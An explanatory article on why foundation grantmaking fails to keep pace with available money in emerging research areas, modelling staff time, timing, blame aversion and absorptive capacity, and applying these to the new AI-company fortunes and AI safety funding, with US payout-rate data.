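# Why philanthropic grantmaking fails to scale with available capital in emerging research areas

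## How foundations turn money into research grants

A charitable foundation holds money for public purposes and gives it away, mostly as grants to other organisations. Many foundations fund research, and some have helped to start new fields by supporting work that governments and universities were not yet ready to fund. Some also hold far more money than they give, even in fields they call urgent, such as biomedical research, pandemic preparedness and AI safety (research on keeping AI systems from doing serious harm). People disagree about why the money does not move faster, partly because a grant can stall at many points between the donor and the researcher.

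### The path of one grant

Suppose four researchers want $1 million over two years to study a problem that no university department covers. The money starts as a donor's assets, often shares in a single company, which must be sold before they can fund salaries. The donor may delay selling because a contract forbids sales for some months after a stock market listing, or because they expect the price to rise. Many donors first move the shares into a foundation. Others use a *donor-advised fund*, an account at a public charity that lets the donor take the tax deduction at once and recommend grants later. The law sets no deadline for each account to pay out its money. Money can therefore count as charitable for years before any of it reaches a researcher.

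The foundation's board then sets a budget for the year and divides it among programmes. The *payout rate* is the foundation's qualifying charitable spending in a year as a share of its assets. US law requires a rate of roughly 5% from private foundations. The board or staff also use a *funding bar*, the minimum expected good per dollar required of a grant. A high bar can leave part of the budget unspent even in a year with many applicants.

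The four researchers now have to come to the attention of a *grantmaker* (many foundations say "program officer"), the person at the foundation who finds, investigates and recommends grants. In *passive grantmaking*, the grantmaker judges the proposals that applicants send in, so the four must know that the foundation exists and guess that it would welcome them. In *active grantmaking*, the grantmaker identifies a gap, then finds or recruits people the foundation can fund to fill it. The grantmaker might even have to introduce the four to one another before they become a team, which takes much more time than reading an application.

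The team writes a proposal with a plan and a budget. If it has no legal entity that can receive a grant, it has to found one or find an established charity willing to hold the money for it. The funder then does *due diligence*, which means checking the project and its people before paying. The grantmaker reads the team's earlier work, calls people who know them, looks for conflicts of interest and may send the proposal to outside reviewers. An *evaluator* is anyone who judges a proposal, whether a staff grantmaker, an outside reviewer or a panel member. A proposal can wait for weeks at this stage because the two or three people able to judge it are busy.

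If the grantmaker still likes the project, a committee, a board or the donor in person has to approve it. Approvers who have never met the applicants may refuse for reasons that have little to do with the research, such as that the project will probably fail or that a newspaper might make fun of it. If they approve it, the grantmaker signs a contract with the team and pays it, often in instalments. The team has to hire before it can spend the money. About eighteen months later, the team asks for a renewal, and the grantmaker must decide whether the work has gone well, possibly before it has produced any results.

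A foundation's yearly spending on grants equals the number of its grantmakers, times the grants each one handles in a year, times the average size of a grant. In a hypothetical example, a grantmaker who handles 30 grants a year at $500,000 each moves $15 million, so a foundation that wants to spend $1 billion a year this way needs about 67 grantmakers. With fewer, each would have to handle more grants or make larger ones. Renewals leave less time for new grants. If every grant lasts two years, every recipient asks for more, and a renewal takes as much work as a new grant, then the grantmaker will spend the whole third year on the 30 recipients from the first year and have no time for new applicants.

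Funders can reduce the amount of searching and evaluation their own staff must do. *Regranting* means giving outside individuals or organisations a budget to make grants on the funder's behalf, so that they do the search and due diligence. An *unrestricted gift* is a grant that the recipient may spend on any part of its work, so the funder has to choose the recipient but doesn't have to judge each project.

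Neither device helps if the recipients cannot use the money. *Absorptive capacity* is the amount of new money a field or organisation can use in a given period without a sharp fall in results per dollar, and *room for more funding* is the extra money that one organisation could use well now. Even a charity with a very simple product has such limits. GiveDirectly sends cash to poor households through mobile phones, so households without a phone need one, at about $15 each. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that GiveDirectly secured investments this year to build a supply chain for many more phones, because it hopes to grow quickly. Research more often lacks trained people and senior researchers who could supervise them, and both take years to train.

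### What makes a research area "emerging"

An emerging research area has few established organisations, few experts, no agreed measures of success and few past results to judge by. Research on wild animal welfare is a fairly clear example. The essay *What if the third wave is a puddle*, which is sceptical about forecasts of a boom in giving, says the wider animal welfare movement also has far fewer organisations than other causes and little good evidence about what works and would still work at a larger scale.

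These conditions make almost every step of making a grant harder. A funder of cancer research can consult thousands of specialists and compare an applicant with decades of earlier grants. In an emerging area, the few people able to judge a proposal may be the applicant's colleagues or rivals, or may be applying for the same funding. If the foundation hires one of them as a grantmaker, the field loses a researcher. Passive grantmaking brings in few proposals, since many of the organisations that ought to apply do not exist yet. When a grant comes up for renewal, there is no agreed way to tell whether a year without results reflects a bad idea or a slow start.

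### What counts as failing to scale

Grantmaking fails to scale when spending grows more slowly than the amount donors say they want to give. Suppose a donor's fortune triples and the donor repeats a promise to give most of it away within twenty years. If yearly grants rise by only half, grantmaking has failed to scale. A donor who announces a plan to spend 4% a year for a century and follows it is saving deliberately, which is not a failure to scale even if critics dislike the plan.

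Real donors are seldom so clear about dates, so the two are hard to tell apart from outside. Bridgespan (2024), a consultancy for nonprofits, found that the 25 most generous givers in the United States had together donated 16% of their current wealth, and that about half of them had passed 20% and said they hoped to give much more. The 16% figure is only suggestive, because it is measured against current wealth, and a donor who gives more every year can still see their percentage fall when the stock market rises. It also doesn't show how much of the rest the donors mean to give now.

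Five explanations compete for the gap:

1. Foundations choose to spend slowly, because they expect money to do more good later or because they want to last.
2. They lack people who can find and judge proposals, so money waits for staff time.
3. They avoid risk, and refuse projects that will probably fail even where a rare success would repay all the failures.
4. They protect their reputation, and refuse grants that could embarrass the donor or the staff.
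5. The field cannot yet use more money, because it has too few researchers and organisations for extra grants to pay for.

If a donor is holding money back out of patience and has said so openly, there is no failure to explain. A shortage of grantmakers is harder to distinguish from a shortage of good projects, because both leave money unspent and the same scarce experts could either evaluate grants or run projects. In principle, the difference should be visible in the applications. If grantmakers are scarce, good proposals wait unread or are never solicited. If good projects are scarce, competent evaluators read every proposal and look for more, but still find little worth funding. If the donor is cautious about failure or embarrassment, there should be proposals that evaluators praised but someone more senior rejected.

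### The size of the present case

The problem has grown in 2026 because AI companies have made one nonprofit and a few hundred or a few thousand people very rich on paper. The estimate that most others repeat comes from *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026) by Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. It adds up three pools of money at May 2026 valuations. The largest belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The other two come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

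| Pool | Calculation | Assets | What the money consists of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of a company worth $850 billion | about $220 billion | Shares that a nonprofit already owns |
| Anthropic's seven founders | 13% of a company worth $900 billion, times the 80% they have pledged | about $90 billion | A pledge, backed by shares the founders own |
| Anthropic's employees | $20–40 billion in donor-advised funds at a $350 billion valuation, adjusted upwards | about $60 billion | A rough guess at the value of shares for charity |

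The total is $370 billion, and 10% of that gives about $37 billion a year. Ransohoff calls 10% conservative because foundations pay out 5–9% a year on average and donor-advised funds 20–25%. It looks closer to the middle, since applying the foundation rates to the first two pools and the donor-advised rates to the employees' pool gives about $28 billion to $43 billion. To reach the higher figure of $100 billion, she also assumes that both companies double in value and that worried donors raise their spending to 15% a year. This gives $111 billion, which she rounds down.

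Americans give about $600 billion a year to charity, so another $37 billion to $100 billion would increase giving by 6% to 17%. Ransohoff thinks existing charities could probably absorb another $50 billion easily, but she worries that there may not be $50 billion worth of projects that these particular donors would find compelling. That sum would cover a year's spending at 333 organisations the size of the Arc Institute, a biomedical research centre that spends about $150 million a year, and far fewer than 333 exist. The shortage she describes therefore depends on the donors' funding bar, and donors with a lower bar or different tastes would find more projects to fund.

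Several other published numbers do not independently support those in Ransohoff's essay. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, has spoken of $40 billion a year, but TNW, a technology news site, traced that figure to the essay. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* accepts about $400 billion in assets and finds a 10% rate plausible, but warns that the range of outcomes is much wider than any single figure suggests. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a separate model, arrives at $311 billion, or $360 billion with Ransohoff's guess about employees, and cautions that estimates that agree on gross wealth may still disagree on usable funding. Nearly all of the wealth it counts depends on two companies in one industry, whose share prices could fall together.

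The Anthropic part of the estimate can now use a market price. In January, when investors valued the company at $350 billion, Fortune (2026) wrote that the founders' pledge could direct tens of billions to charity. The 13% share used in the May estimate would put it at about $36 billion. When the company listed in November, the pledge was worth $112 billion, according to Pollard. That figure is consistent with the founders' holdings. Each of the seven had about 240 million shares before the sale, worth about $140 billion in total at the offer price of $83, and 80% of that is $112 billion. The pledge therefore tripled in value in ten months, although the founders promised nothing new. Replacing the earlier $90 billion figure with $112 billion raises the total for the three pools to about $390 billion.

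The OpenAI figure is less reliable because it probably reflects an older valuation. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values the foundation's stake at $130 billion, which implies a company worth $500 billion. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) reports that the foundation promised in March to grant $1 billion over the following year and to build up its capacity as a funder.

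Very little of this is cash. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026), the seven founders each sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering, for a total of $1.96 billion, and each still holds about 237 million. (Anthropic raised another $79.4 billion, which belongs to the company.) The value of the remaining shares depends on the market price, which fell from $111.50 at the first public trade on November 19 to $81.91 at the close on November 24. That drop reduced the value of the four-fifths the founders have pledged by about $39 billion, slightly more than the whole yearly flow in the May estimate.

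Contracts also limit when people can sell or give away their shares. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), insiders other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares from the first day of trading. Those shares are worth about $26 billion at the offer price, but the group includes directors, consultants and former staff, and outsiders cannot tell how many of them sold. According to Novaknown's reading of the prospectus, employees may sell another 35% of their locked-up shares once Anthropic has published its figures for 2026. The founders have to wait until May 2027, roughly six months after the listing, before they may sell 29% of their own. Pollard reports that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring.

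Anthropic matches its employees' gifts of equity with Class N stock, which has no voting rights but the same economic rights as ordinary shares, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Olson writes that early employees had a three-to-one match, so each share they donated put four into charity, and that roughly half the staff take part in donation matching. Like the employees' own gifts, the matching stock can't pay for anything until a charity or donor-advised fund sells it.

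Another pool of money has emerged since the May estimate. In *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. At Pollard's valuation of $1.5 trillion, 5% is worth $75 billion. Counting only the 13.4 billion shares outstanding, at $83 each, it is worth $56 billion; the larger valuation probably includes options and other shares not yet issued. The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, rather than a registered charity. Anthropic says this structure keeps different forms of giving open.

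Nobody has said how much of any of these sums will go to research. The examples in the fund's announcement are large donations to traditional nonprofits, direct payments to particular populations, and help for workers displaced by AI. One of the first gifts by a founder to become public, which the US Treasury Secretary described on television the day after the listing, will go to a savings programme for children.

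## Models of how fast a foundation can give

Four simple models cover the five explanations for unspent money. Fear of failure and fear of embarrassment share a model because they affect a grantmaker in the same way. Each model has a formula and an invented example, followed by real figures where funders have published them.

### Staff time

The number of grants a person makes in a year depends on how much time they have and how long each grant takes:

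> yearly giving = evaluators × (hours each has for investigation ÷ hours per grant) × average grant

Suppose a hypothetical foundation has ten evaluators, each with 1,200 hours a year to investigate grants after meetings, holidays and other duties. Each grant takes 60 hours to investigate, so each evaluator can make 20 grants a year. At $500,000 per grant, the foundation can give $100 million a year.

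The 60 hours include time spent on proposals the evaluators reject. If they study three proposals for 20 hours each and fund one, that grant has taken 60 hours. A foundation that raises its funding bar therefore gives more slowly, because its evaluators must study more proposals for each one they fund.

In principle, a change to any of the four quantities could double the total:

| Change | From | To | What it costs |
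|---|---|---|---|
| Hire evaluators | 10 | 20 | Ten salaries, and the time of the people who recruit and train them |
| Free up hours | 1,200 | 2,400 | More than a full-time year, so this can go only part of the way |
| Investigate less | 60 hours | 30 hours | More mistakes |
| Make larger grants | $500,000 | $1 million | More money lost when a recipient fails, and nothing for new applicants |

Hiring takes time to have its full effect. If each existing evaluator spends 200 hours of the first year on recruiting and training, and each newcomer does half the normal amount of investigation, the twenty evaluators together grant $133 million that year rather than $200 million.

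Shorter investigations can let a foundation fund more useful work, even if more of its grants fail. Suppose one grant in five turns out to be worthless after a 60-hour investigation, and three in ten after a 30-hour one. If halving the investigation time lets the foundation give $200 million instead of $100 million, it funds $140 million of useful work instead of $80 million. The extra $100 million buys only $60 million of useful work. That is worthwhile if the money would otherwise sit in an account for decades, but not if it could have paid for better-checked grants a year later.

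A foundation can also make several smaller changes at once. Twelve evaluators who each have 1,400 hours and spend 50 hours per grant would give away $202 million if the average grant were $600,000. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving describes how it shortened its investigations, made larger grants and began hiring aggressively. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. A $10 million grant for an institute that will draw mathematicians into AI safety took 12 days from the first conversation to approval.

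Hours per grant also depend on whether grantmakers seek out projects themselves or wait for applications. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, written from inside Coefficient Giving, active grantmaking requires strategy work and headhunting, which take far more staff time per dollar than judging applications. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers closed an open call for proposals to make time for that work. In the formula, this change appears as a loss of efficiency, even if the resulting projects are better than any that applicants would have proposed.

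Real funders move similar sums per staff member with very different numbers of grants. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a table of best guesses from August 2026, lists 226 published AI safety grants by Coefficient Giving in 2025, worth $400 million, and about 70 staff in that area, or about three grants and $5.7 million per staff member. Manifund, a regranting platform with one staff member, made 234 grants worth $6 million in total. Four other funders in the table moved roughly $4 million to $5 million per staff member. These ratios are rough, because not all staff are evaluators and the staff counts probably date from 2026. Expected giving for 2026 ranges from about $4 million per staff member to $125 million per staff member at the OpenAI Foundation, which has two people on AI safety. The number of grantmakers is therefore a poor guide to how much money a funder can move unless the size of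 its grants is also known.

### Giving now or later

A foundation with enough staff may still prefer to wait. Waiting does more good when

> good per dollar later × (1 + *r*)^*T* × (1 − *q*)^*T* > good per dollar now

where *r* is the yearly investment return after inflation, *T* is the number of years of waiting, and *q* is the yearly chance that the money is lost or comes too late to matter. In an invented case with a 5% return and a 2% yearly risk, a dollar saved for ten years is worth $1.33 on average. Waiting is then rational as long as grants in ten years' time are at least three-quarters as good as today's. If the yearly risk is 10%, the saved dollar is worth only 57 cents, and later grants must be about 1.8 times as good.

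Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, published unusually full reasoning about how fast to give. Its advisers were the charity evaluator GiveWell and the Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving). GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) set a yearly budget of 5% of the available capital. This was only the legal minimum for private foundations. It was also roughly what the couple could expect to earn after inflation, so their capital would stay about the same size.

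Within the budget, a grant had to look clearly better than giving the same sum in cash to extremely poor people through GiveDirectly. GiveWell assumed that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to a person's income, and the average American had about 100 times the income of a GiveDirectly recipient. A programme in the United States therefore had to produce more than $100 of benefit per dollar spent.

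The couple wanted to give away most of their wealth during their lifetimes. The budget was due to rise as their advisers got better at finding grants, so waiting was partly a bet that the advisers would improve. If staff expect to choose grants twice as well in ten years, waiting is the better choice even with the 10% yearly risk in the example above.

A year later, Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, kept the 5% budget but had doubts about the benchmark. The question was how much good the "last dollar" would do, meaning money the foundation gives when its capital has nearly run out. GiveWell estimated that most of its top charities did three to seven times as much good as cash transfers. Karnofsky imagined four ways the foundation might later find something five times as good as those charities, such as a large need for work on AI risk, and gave each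 a 10% chance. If the four are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. A saved dollar is then worth 0.34 × 5 = 1.7 times as much as a dollar given to the charities now, even if it does no good in the other 66% of cases.

The result depends heavily on the four possibilities being independent. If they were either all true or all false, the chance would be 10% and the same calculation would give 0.5, which favours giving now. Karnofsky called the conclusion a "very tentative, unstable guess".

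The budget was not the tightest limit. Giving in 2016 was well below 5%, although the value of the grants that staff had finished investigating rose from under $20 million to over $100 million. GiveWell had written in 2015 that its staff time was scarce relative to money. The apparent policy of patience was at least partly a shortage of evaluators, though the funder itself had decided how quickly to add staff.

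The same reasoning now favors faster giving. Coefficient Giving wrote in December 2025 that Good Ventures' available assets had risen about 50% since the end of 2023 and that it wanted to give faster. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, expects many new donors to take the best opportunities in later years. Good Ventures can therefore do more good by spending now, which also gives its recipients the time they need to grow before larger sums reach them. But a decision to spend does not by itself produce grants. Good Ventures committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, and by the end of November it had funded 30 of the recommended grants, worth $373 million, though more may have followed in December.

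AI safety funders face a higher *q* than most. Some expect transformative AI within a few years, after which their money might be useless. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models spending using AI timelines, capital growth and diminishing returns. It finds that spending just over 1% a year, as earlier advice recommended, could do as much as 40% worse than the best schedule.

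Many of these donors also hold their wealth in AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose 80% of their value within two years. One commenter cited an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. For a donor who holds only these shares, a 10% chance of an 80% loss is an expected loss of 8% over two years, which offsets most of a 5% yearly return. Another commenter pointed out that the loss might matter less because money for AI safety could be less valuable if AI had stalled.

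### Unequal blame

A foundation can have money, staff and good proposals and still refuse a grant if the person deciding gains little from a success and loses a lot from a failure. Two sums show the conflict:

> value to the world = chance of success × benefit − cost
>
> value to the grantmaker = chance of success × credit − chance of failure × blame

Suppose a project costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of producing $30 million in benefits and a 90% chance of producing nothing. Its expected net value is 0.1 × $30 million − $1 million, or $2 million, so the foundation should fund it. But if the grantmaker gains two points of standing with the board for a success and loses one point for a failure, their expected change in standing is 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.7 points, so they turn the project down.

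At those stakes, the grantmaker will refuse every project with less than a one-in-three chance of success. Even a tenfold increase in a project's benefit won't change that decision unless the grantmaker's credit for success also grows. The grantmaker will approve the 10% project only if the board rewards a success more than nine times as heavily as it punishes a failure. The board could also judge grants in batches. Among twenty such projects, the chance of at least one success is 88%, so a grantmaker judged only on the combined result faces a much lower risk of punishment.

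Additional approvers make the problem worse. If three people must each approve a grant, and each independently accepts 80% of the grants that deserve funding, only 51% of those grants get through. With two approvers, 64% do. Removing an approver therefore saves time and reduces the share of deserving grants lost to caution.

A funder with too few staff might sensibly avoid a controversial grant even if nobody there feared blame, because controversy can take up staff time. Karnofsky describes how a grant to Fed Up, a campaign on monetary policy, led to unfounded speculation about the funder's motives and follow-up from reporters. At the invented foundation above, spending 100 staff hours on such enquiries would mean making 1.7 fewer grants, or giving about $830,000 less. In Karnofsky's experience, though, these problems were very rarely overwhelming and mattered mainly for borderline grants.

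Karnofsky's caution could also increase giving. The 2016 update recommended $50 million for GiveWell's top charities, although the "last dollar" argument favoured saving the money. Karnofsky was uncomfortable relying almost entirely on unconventional causes, because the case for them might be fundamentally wrong. This was self-doubt rather than fear of punishment, but a reader could not tell which from the list of grants alone.

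### Absorptive capacity

The term absorptive capacity comes from research on companies. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, defined it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, so a company that neglects a technology early on may never catch up. Hiring one specialist may not be enough, because colleagues need some background to understand what the specialist tells them.

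In philanthropy, the term usually refers to money rather than knowledge. The older idea about knowledge still helps explain why a field cannot use new money at once, since earlier funding helped produce today's researchers. It also applies to foundations. A foundation that has never worked in a field will struggle to recognise a good proposal, and one expert on its staff can't do much if the board can't follow their reasoning. GiveWell's 2015 policy allowed for this by exempting the first grants in a new cause, which were mainly for learning, from comparison with cash transfers.

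A simple curve shows what happens as more money enters a field in one year:

> good done by the next dollar = 8 × ½^(spending ÷ *K*)

*K* is the amount of spending that halves the return. In a hypothetical field, *K* starts at $100 million and rises to $200 million after the number of trained researchers doubles.

| Already spent this year | Good done by the next dollar, before training | Good done by the next dollar, after training |
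|---|---|---|
| $0 | ████████ 8.0 | ████████ 8.0 |
| $100 million | ████ 4.0 | ██████ 5.7 |
| $200 million | ██ 2.0 | ████ 4.0 |
| $300 million | █ 1.0 | ███ 2.8 |
| $400 million | ▌ 0.5 | ██ 2.0 |

A funder with a bar of 2 can use $200 million before the training and $400 million after it. If the funder lowers its bar to 1, the sums rise to $300 million and $600 million.

If each researcher can train one other person in two years, the field can at best double in two years, however large the grants are. A donor who waits for a field to be ready may also be withholding the grants it needs to become ready. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) raises a related concern about a much older field, where there may not be enough fundable plans, or leaders to carry them out, when new donors arrive.

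### Chuzeville's model of AI safety

*AI safety philanthropic capital*, a model Pierre Chuzeville published in July 2026, estimates how much of the fortunes of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders would reach AI safety after the owners have sold shares, decided how much to pay out and divided the money among causes. In the base case, AI safety receives $0.22 billion in 2025 and $0.41 billion in 2027. In 2028, when both fortunes become available, donors seek to give $6.84 billion, but the field can use only $0.92 billion responsibly. About $20 billion in unspent money accumulates by the end of 2032, and the field catches up with the donors in 2033.

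A demand of $6.84 billion a year would exceed all philanthropic funding for AI safety up to mid-2026, which 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts, as a best guess, at less than $5 billion. Chuzeville, who calls the model a scenario rather than a forecast, also assumes that the amount the field can use will reach $14.86 billion in 2035, which requires growth of about 50% every year from 2028.

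Chuzeville's early figures already look too low. Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million in 2025, well above the baseline for the entire field. In September it expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, more than the estimated limit for 2028.

Part of the difference may come from definitions. Coefficient Giving's figures include security and field-building, while Chuzeville counts only "strict" AI safety. *AI safety funder bulletin* uses a third definition. Its rows for 2025 add up to roughly $550 million, with some double counting. The strict definition would have to exclude 60% of that to bring it down to $220 million, which is hard to believe.

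Timing probably explains more. Funders count a commitment in the year they make it, but recipients may spend the money over several years. Coefficient Giving has recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and $68 million over three for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. Suppose, as a simplification, that it pays all its grants evenly over two years. Recipients would then have received about $260 million in 2025, close to Chuzeville's baseline, and would receive about $680 million in 2026, well below the 2028 limit. The $1 billion figure is also in some doubt. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving will give $2 billion to all causes in 2026, half of it through GiveWell. The other half must also cover biosecurity and animal welfare.

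Differences of scope can make the 2028 limit of $0.92 billion plausible, but not the forecast path leading up to it. If new commitments stayed at $1 billion, payments would reach $1 billion in 2027. Even if only 63% of that counted as strict AI safety, the share that would reduce $351 million to $220 million, one funder would still be paying $630 million. That is about 50% more than Chuzeville expects the whole field to receive that year.

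The sudden jump comes from assuming that both fortunes become available in 2028. Other money has arrived sooner. *AI safety funder bulletin* expects $350 million in 2026 from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. If funding rises over several years instead of one, organisations have more time to train people, and the field could probably use more money in 2028 than Chuzeville estimates.

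The demand could also be much smaller. The $6.84 billion is about 2.3% of the two fortunes, and it would go to a single cause. A contributor to Asterisk notes that in earlier waves of new wealth, rich donors tended to give away about 1% to 1.5% a year. At that rate, the same $300 billion would produce $3 billion to $4.5 billion a year for all causes. That rate is based on wealthy individuals, so it may not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, but giving at that rate would shrink the $20 billion backlog considerably and might eliminate it.

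### Telling the models apart

The limits can be combined in one formula:

> yearly giving = the smallest of the budget, what staff can approve and what the field can use above the funding bar

Suppose a foundation has a budget of $300 million and staff who can approve $100 million in grants, in a field that can use $200 million. It gives $100 million. If it doubles its staff, it gives $200 million. Doubling the staff again doesn't increase giving, because the field can't use more money. Staff also approve less when they are blamed more for funding bad grants than for missing good ones. If this leads senior people to refuse 30% of the money that evaluators recommend, the original $100 million falls to $70 million.

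The most useful test is to add evaluators, keep the funding bar where it is and see what happens:

| Giving | What else happens | Likely limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | The extra grants do about as well as the old ones | Staff time |
| Stays flat | The foundation has already spent its chosen budget | A decision to give later |
| Stays flat | Evaluators recommend more grants, but senior people refuse them | Unequal blame |
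| Stays flat | Evaluators search more widely and find little above the bar | Absorptive capacity |
| Rises | The extra grants do much worse | Absorptive capacity, with a bar that has slipped |

The new evaluators should come from outside the field, because recruiting them from within it would reduce the capacity the test is meant to measure. Results also take years to appear. A quicker version would ask independent experts to rate a mix of old and new grant proposals without telling them which are which.

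Comparing the results per dollar of Coefficient Giving's 2024 AI safety grants with those of its far larger 2026 commitments would test Chuzeville's limit. The size of the 2026 commitments alone does not disprove the limit, because a funder can always exceed it by accepting worse results. If the 2026 grants produce about as much per dollar as the 2024 grants, the limit was too low. If they produce much less, the money went out faster than the field could use it.

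## What payout records show

US private foundations must report their assets and charitable spending to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) every year. The returns combine spending on all causes, so they don't show how much any one research field receives. They can still help test the first of the five explanations, that foundations choose to spend slowly, because they show how many foundations give about as little as the law allows.

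### The 5% rule

Congress first required a yearly payout in the Tax Reform Act of 1969, after government investigators found that some foundations were building up assets without making grants in proportion. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Private Foundations and the 5 Percent Payout Rule*, a foundation initially had to pay out its whole net income or 6% of the market value of its assets, whichever was higher. Lawmakers expected investments to return 8% a year and inflation to run at 2%, which would let a foundation pay out 6% indefinitely. But investments lost value over the 1970s when adjusted for inflation, and Congress cut the rate to 5% in 1976. By 1974, almost 5,000 foundations, about 15% of those that mainly make grants, had given up their foundation status. Philanthropy Roundtable, which speaks for donors and opposes a higher minimum, blames the payout rule for these departures,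 though the same Act imposed several other restrictions.

A foundation must pay out at least 5% of the average value of its investments over the year, after leaving out buildings and art it uses for charitable work and subtracting 1.5% as a cash allowance. For a foundation with $10 million in investments, the minimum is 5% of $9.85 million, or $492,500, before a small adjustment for tax. In *Investing with Purpose*, Binfarè and Zimmerschied (2023) used IRS data from 1991 to 2016 and found that deductions lower the minimum by about 0.15 percentage points on average, so a foundation that reports a payout of 4.85% may be meeting the legal minimum exactly.

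Grants to charities, salaries, office costs, travel, investments made for charitable purposes, and gifts to donor-advised funds all count towards the minimum payout. A foundation can therefore count the cost of hiring more grantmakers, but if it always spends exactly the minimum, every extra dollar of salary means a dollar less in grants.

A foundation has until the end of the following year to pay out each year's minimum. If it pays more than it owes, it can count the excess toward its minimums over the next five years, so one that pays 8% in one year could pay 4.4% in each of the next five. It can also set money aside for up to 60 months for certain projects. A foundation that still falls short owes a tax of 30% of the missing amount, and another 100% if it doesn't pay within ninety days of a notice from the IRS. According to *Many Large Private Foundations Fail to Pay Out 5% of Assets*,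 the Musk Foundation paid out $160 million in 2022, $234 million less than its minimum, and risked the 30% tax if it did not make up the difference.

### How much foundations pay out

Candid, a nonprofit that collects data on foundations, surveys them every year. Sato (2026), in *Foundation giving is up*, reports that the median payout rate has stayed at 5% for five years, despite the pandemic, high inflation and swings in the stock market. The average has ranged from 6.7% to 7.5% because some foundations pay out far more than the rest. The latest survey drew 542 replies, a response rate of only 8%. Among them, 288 independent foundations gave a payout rate for 2025:

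| Payout rate | Number of foundations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | ███ 30 | 10% |
| 5–5.4% | ██████████████ 142 | 49% |
| 5.5–5.9% | ██ 17 | 6% |
| 6–9.9% | ███████ 66 | 23% |
| Over 10% | ███ 33 | 11% |

Sato left out foundations that plan to spend all their money and close, so the table probably makes foundations as a whole look slightly more cautious than they are. One respondent wrote that their foundation had "backed into" its payout rate while working out what the law required. Sato thinks this is typical, and that most foundations never make a strategic choice about how fast to give.

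The survey got so few replies that it could easily have missed foundations that behave differently. But tax returns, which foundations can't decline to file, give nearly the same result. *The 5 Percent Foundation Payout Requirement May Be a Floor* (Flannery, 2023) reports yearly median payout rates between 5.2% and 5.6% from 2015 to 2021. For foundations with at least $1 billion, the median was usually 5.0% or 5.1%, and it fell to 4.6% in 2021. Flannery could use only electronic returns, which about 65% of foundations filed until 2019 and about 95% afterwards, so some of the change over time may reflect wider coverage.

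Flannery works at the Institute for Policy Studies, which has proposed doubling the minimum to 10%. Philanthropy Roundtable opposes that idea but mostly agrees on the figures. It cites an IRS median of 5.5% for 2018, from more than 100,000 returns, but emphasizes the average, which is usually above 7%. Averages include foundations without endowments, which pay out at much higher rates. A study for the Council of Michigan Foundations found median rates of 60% or more among these foundations, compared with 5.3% to 5.7% among those with endowments.

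John Seitz, whose firm FoundationMark tracks foundations' investments, examined the 40 largest foundations. Of the 36 with five years of records, 14 had average payouts below 5% of assets. *Many Large Private Foundations Fail to Pay Out 5% of Assets* also gives the number as 17, which includes three foundations with shorter records. The Simons Foundation had the highest average, 11.8%. Good Ventures, which had set itself a 5% budget in 2015, averaged 5.3%, and the Lilly Endowment averaged 4.1%.

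A foundation can legally pay out less than 5% of its current assets, because the rules let it base the payout on the previous year's value. If its investments grow by 10% a year and it pays 5% of the previous year's value, its payout will be about 4.5% of the current value each year. Seitz adds that a foundation invested in private equity or property may not learn what its assets were worth until a couple of months after the year ends.

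Family foundations have moved somewhat further from the minimum. The National Center for Family Philanthropy's *More Family Foundations are Paying More than Five Percent Annually* reports that 25% of family foundations spent the minimum in its 2025 survey, down from 38% in 2015, and that 26% spent between 6% and 10%. These results are compatible with a median near 5% across all foundations, because the median stays there as long as half of them pay about that much or less.

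One of NCFP's examples, the Duchossois Family Foundation, funded an emerging research area. After receiving a $100 million endowment from a family member, it gave the University of Chicago $50 million over five years for an institute studying the immune system and the microbiome. It had never made so large a grant for a new science. The gift raised its payout far above 5%, and it paid out 15.4% in 2020, when it also gave existing recipients an extra $5 million in unrestricted support. It still had about $142 million at the end of that year, more than it had projected before the pandemic. A foundation can evidently spend quickly without many grantmakers if it finds one institution able to use a very large grant, although rising markets helped this one afford it.

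### What a median at the legal minimum implies

Most foundations probably choose a payout rate near the minimum first and then make enough grants to reach it. If a shortage of grantmakers usually limited payouts, rates should vary with each foundation's staff. Some foundations would run out of staff time at 6% and others at 9%, and it is unlikely that half of them would run out between 5% and 5.4%.

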